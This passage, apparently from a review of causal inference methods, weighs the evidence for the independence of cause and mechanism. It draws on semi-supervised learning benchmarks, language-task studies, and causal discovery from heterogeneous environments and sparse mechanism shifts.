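Schölkopf and colleagues collected results from three published studies, without running new experiments, and sorted the datasets by hand. They called a dataset anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the output or shared a hidden cause with it. They called it causal if some inputs caused the output and none was an effect of it or shared a hidden cause with it. They called it unclear if they could not decide.

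| Study | Datasets | Judged causal | Result on causal datasets | Result on anticausal or confounded datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark chapter, 11 semi-supervised methods | 8 | 1 | No significant improvement | Improvement on most |
| Classification, self-training | 26 | 3 | No significant improvement | Improvement on several |
| Regression | 31 | 9 | Usually little improvement | Improvement on all 7 |

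The benchmark chapter compared semi-supervised methods with unrelated ordinary ones, so a difference in their results could come from the methods rather than from the unlabelled data. The classification study gives a cleaner comparison because it uses self-training, in which a program labels the unlabelled inputs itself and then learns from them. Without unlabelled inputs, self-training is identical to the ordinary method.

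In the regression study, the test of whether semi-supervised learning helped gave a p-value of 0.0156 for the seven anticausal datasets and 0.65 for the nine causal ones. The anticausal p-value is the smallest this test can give with seven datasets, and it means that all seven improved. The causal result is weaker evidence, because a test on nine datasets can easily miss a small benefit. The three studies include at most 13 causal datasets in total. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that sorting datasets into causal and anticausal was subjective, and they call their analysis preliminary.

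Also, only the causal datasets can provide evidence against the principle. On anticausal datasets, unlabelled effects may help but need not, so a failure to help does not count against the principle.

### Language data

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, extended the comparison to language tasks. They determined each task's causal direction from the order in which people produced the data. Summarising is causal, because a person writes the summary from an existing article. Inferring a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, because the opinion leads to the text. Some tasks, such as question answering, can be either. Answering is anticausal if annotators choose a passage and then write a question about it, and causal if someone types a question into a search engine and an annotator then finds the answer.

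Jin and colleagues first tested whether the principle holds for translation, using six datasets in which they could tell the original from the translation. They split each dataset into ten blocks, ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the data. They encoded the first block as if every word were equally likely, then encoded each later block using a model trained on the blocks before it. A language model encoded one side of the dataset alone, and a translation model encoded the other side given the first. The table shows the total code lengths in thousands of bits.

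| Original | Translation | Original first | Translation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish | English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English | French | 524 | 590 |
| French | English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish | French | 759 | 811 |
| French | Spanish | 721 | 761 |

The causal direction has the shorter code in five of the six datasets. If each direction were equally likely to have the shorter code, a result at least this strong would occur 11 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest that the exception may come from the small size of the dataset or from confounding, such as the grammar and meaning that both languages share.

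The code lengths are hard to interpret as estimates of Kolmogorov complexity. In the first dataset, the Spanish text takes 106 thousand bits alone but 2,034 thousand bits given the English original. Extra information cannot make an ideal code more than a constant longer, because the code can ignore it, so at least one of the two models is far from ideal. Because the translation models account for nearly all of each total, the test mostly measures whether it is easier to predict translations from originals than originals from translations, not whether P(original) and P(translation | original) share information.

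In a controlled experiment, Jin and colleagues enciphered English text by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that the same step both enciphers and deciphers. They then added noise, such as masked and reordered words, to whichever version served as the effect. Semi-supervised learning raised the score for predicting the effect by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the two datasets, and the score for recovering the cause by 38 points in both. However, their semi-supervised method also trained the program to repair corrupted text, which resembles removing the added noise. This may have helped it recover the cause whether or not the principle holds.

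Finally, they compared published results on semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, a program that has learned from a large labelled dataset, such as news articles, uses a small labelled sample to adjust to another kind of data, such as medical notes.

| Average gain (standard deviation) | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (4.23), 55 results | 1.70 (2.05), 50 results |
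| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (6.57), 22 results | 1.26 (1.79), 11 results |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.011 and p = 0.023). The average gain from unlabelled data was almost zero for causal tasks, as the principle predicts, but the spread was so large that many individual results must have been several points better or worse than the ordinary method's.

The two groups also differ in the kind of output they require. The causal group includes summarising, parsing and tagging, which produce a long or structured output, whereas typical anticausal tasks require choosing one label for a whole text. Unlabelled text might help more with choosing a label for reasons unrelated to causal direction. Jin and colleagues add that researchers have put different amounts of effort into different tasks, and that selection may have biased the published results.

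The domain adaptation result is even harder to attribute to the principle. If the mechanism is the same for news articles and medical notes, a program that has learned it well needs no adaptation, so we could equally expect a small gain on causal tasks. The gain could be large if the program had learned the mechanism only for inputs common in news articles. The principle alone does not determine which effect is larger.

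### When unlabelled causes do help

Unlabelled causes can improve predictions even when they contain no information about the mechanism. Suppose an analyst approximates y = x², from the earlier braking example, with a straight line. If all speeds are equally common, the line with the smallest average squared error is x − 1/6. If fast driving is more common, so that the density of speeds is 2x, the best line is 1.2x − 0.3. A large sample of speeds therefore helps the analyst choose the line, although it contains no information about braking.

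von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, accept this exception. A program tries to minimise its average error, and P(cause) determines how much each input counts towards the average. The effect disappears if the program can represent the true mechanism and has enough labelled data. A gain on a causal dataset is therefore not proof that cause and mechanism share information, which makes the 2012 prediction difficult to refute.

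The same reasoning applies to covariate shift, in which P(X) changes between training and use but P(Y | X) does not. Unlabelled inputs from the new setting show where accuracy now matters most. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) points out that if X is the effect, these inputs can also reveal a change in P(X | Y), which changes P(Y | X) too. If X is the cause, they reveal only P(X).

Real prediction tasks often use both causes and effects as inputs. A doctor may predict a disease from risk factors, like age and smoking, and from symptoms. Under the principle, the distribution of the risk factors contains no information about how to predict the disease from these inputs, but P(symptoms | risk factors) may. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore look for clusters among the symptoms of patients with the same risk factors, instead of among all patients. In one of their simulated examples,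 there are two classes, and the points in each follow a different straight line. Standard methods would divide the points by the value of the cause and be wrong about half the time, whereas clustering around the two lines would recover the classes.

Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend this to any combination of causes, effects and other causes of those effects. They train a separate generator for the given causal structure and use it to produce artificial labelled examples. Their method did better than the alternatives on simulated and real data, but the investigator must know the causal graph in advance.

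### When cause and mechanism both change

Unlabelled data come from a single distribution. Data from several environments allow a more direct test of independence, because we can see whether cause and mechanism change together. Invariant causal prediction fails if every distribution changes, but independent changes can still identify the causal direction.

Suppose there are four countries, one for each combination of two shares of low cities and two climates. The table uses the same probabilities as the earlier country comparisons.

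| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(low) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(warm given high) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P(warm given low) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(warm) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| P(low given warm) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| P(low given cold) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

No probability is the same in all four countries. But across the countries, P(low) has a correlation of exactly zero with both P(warm | low) and P(warm | high), which describe the effect of altitude on temperature. In the reverse direction, P(warm) has a correlation of 0.65 with P(low | warm) and 0.77 with P(low | cold).

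Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, turn this asymmetry into a method:

1. Add the environment, or the time of each observation, to the data as an extra variable. Then use the PC algorithm to find which variables are linked. Variables linked to the extra variable have changing mechanisms.
2. If only one of two linked variables has a changing mechanism, infer the direction from what stays the same.
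3. If both do, measure how strongly the changes in P(X) depend on the changes in P(Y | X), and likewise for P(Y) and P(X | Y). Choose the direction with the weaker dependence. If both are strong, suspect a common cause of the changes and leave the direction open.

Huang and colleagues' measure detects any form of dependence, not only correlation, and works for gradual as well as sudden changes. In simulations with up to six variables, their method recovered causal graphs better than three alternatives. However, they generated the changes in each mechanism separately, so the simulated data satisfied the principle by design. Two of the alternatives also assumed linear relations, but most of the simulated data had nonlinear ones.

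Huang and colleagues applied the method to brain scans and stock returns, where the true causal graph is unknown. Among ten Hong Kong stocks from 2006 to 2010, the inferred arrows tended to run from companies to their part-owners, for example from Hang Seng Bank to HSBC. The Tübingen pairs list the same direction for these two banks. Huang and colleagues consider the results consistent with background knowledge of the market, but such agreement is much weaker evidence than accuracy measured against known causal directions.

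The same results raise a doubt about whether mechanisms change independently. The method estimated that the mechanisms of several stocks changed at around the same times, in mid-2007 and mid-2008, which Huang and colleagues connect to the financial crisis. In the brain scans, the mechanisms of several regions changed when the volunteer switched between resting and doing a task. One outside event can thus change many mechanisms at once. The method allows for this by treating the event as a common cause, but these results are not direct evidence that the mechanisms changed independently.

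### Sparse shifts

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is the related claim that a change in conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms. It doesn't follow from the independence principle. If each mechanism had a 90 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others, most of them would usually change.

Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that sparse changes in mechanisms identify the causal direction between two variables. As in the earlier comparisons of countries, a change in one mechanism in the causal direction appears as two changes in the reverse direction if faithfulness holds.

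For larger graphs, one method compares every pair of environments and counts how many conditional distributions differ under each candidate graph. No candidate graph has a lower count than the true graph. Comparing pairs matters because every mechanism may have changed somewhere in a large collection of environments, even if any two environments differ in only a few mechanisms.

The number of environments this requires depends on how often mechanisms change. Suppose there are two variables, and each mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between any two environments. With n environments and perfect tests, the count singles out the true direction with a probability of at least

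1 − 2(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋,

where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. This guarantees 95 per cent with 26 environments if ρ is 0.5, and with 80 if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. Changes that are very rare or very common are less informative, because two environments then seldom differ in exactly one mechanism.

Simulations confirmed that accuracy rises with the number of environments and falls when changes are very rare or very common. The only real dataset contains measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. Perry and colleagues took the links from the accepted network and used changes between conditions only to choose their directions. Most of the directions matched the accepted network, and the mismatches involved links that biologists suspect are part of a loop or whose direction is disputed.

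This is encouraging for the method but is weak evidence of how common sparse shifts are in nature. As *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) notes, biological interventions usually target one feature at a time, so sparsity in such data reflects the experimenters' choices. Perry and colleagues themselves call sparsity a hypothesis that is not easy to verify.

### Measuring independent change directly

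A direct test would be to take a system with a known causal direction, estimate P(cause) and P(effect | cause) in many environments, and check whether the two vary together. Recent studies with such data tend to assume that the two vary independently and use that assumption for another purpose.

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) tests for confounding using data on treatments and outcomes from several environments, such as hospitals. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients, more so in some hospitals than in others, and nobody records severity. The drug will look less effective in hospitals where this tendency is stronger, so the estimated effect will vary with the pattern of prescribing. The method assumes that the true mechanisms vary independently, so it treats this dependence as a sign of confounding.

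*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* uses similar reasoning in treating variables that often shift together as likely to share a hidden influence. In genetics, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists several studies that model perturbing a gene as changing some distributions while the mechanisms stay fixed, which is again an assumption.

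These methods can be useful if the principle is true, but they cannot test it, because they treat any dependence between cause and mechanism as evidence of a hidden cause. To distinguish a hidden cause from a failure of the principle, an investigator would need to rule out confounding by other means. For example, they could randomise the cause within each environment, then compare the resulting estimate of the mechanism with the distribution the cause had before the experiment.

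Such a study would need about 85 environments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between one feature of the cause and one feature of the mechanism at the usual significance level. The estimates of the two features should also come from separate samples, since errors in a shared sample can make unrelated quantities look related.

Measurements would be easier in a laboratory but could provide less evidence. If an experimenter sets the input and the mechanism with separate random numbers, the two will vary independently even if they don't do so outside the laboratory. The test needs settings that nobody chose for it, such as the altitudes and climates of many countries, or the doses that doctors in many hospitals already prescribe.
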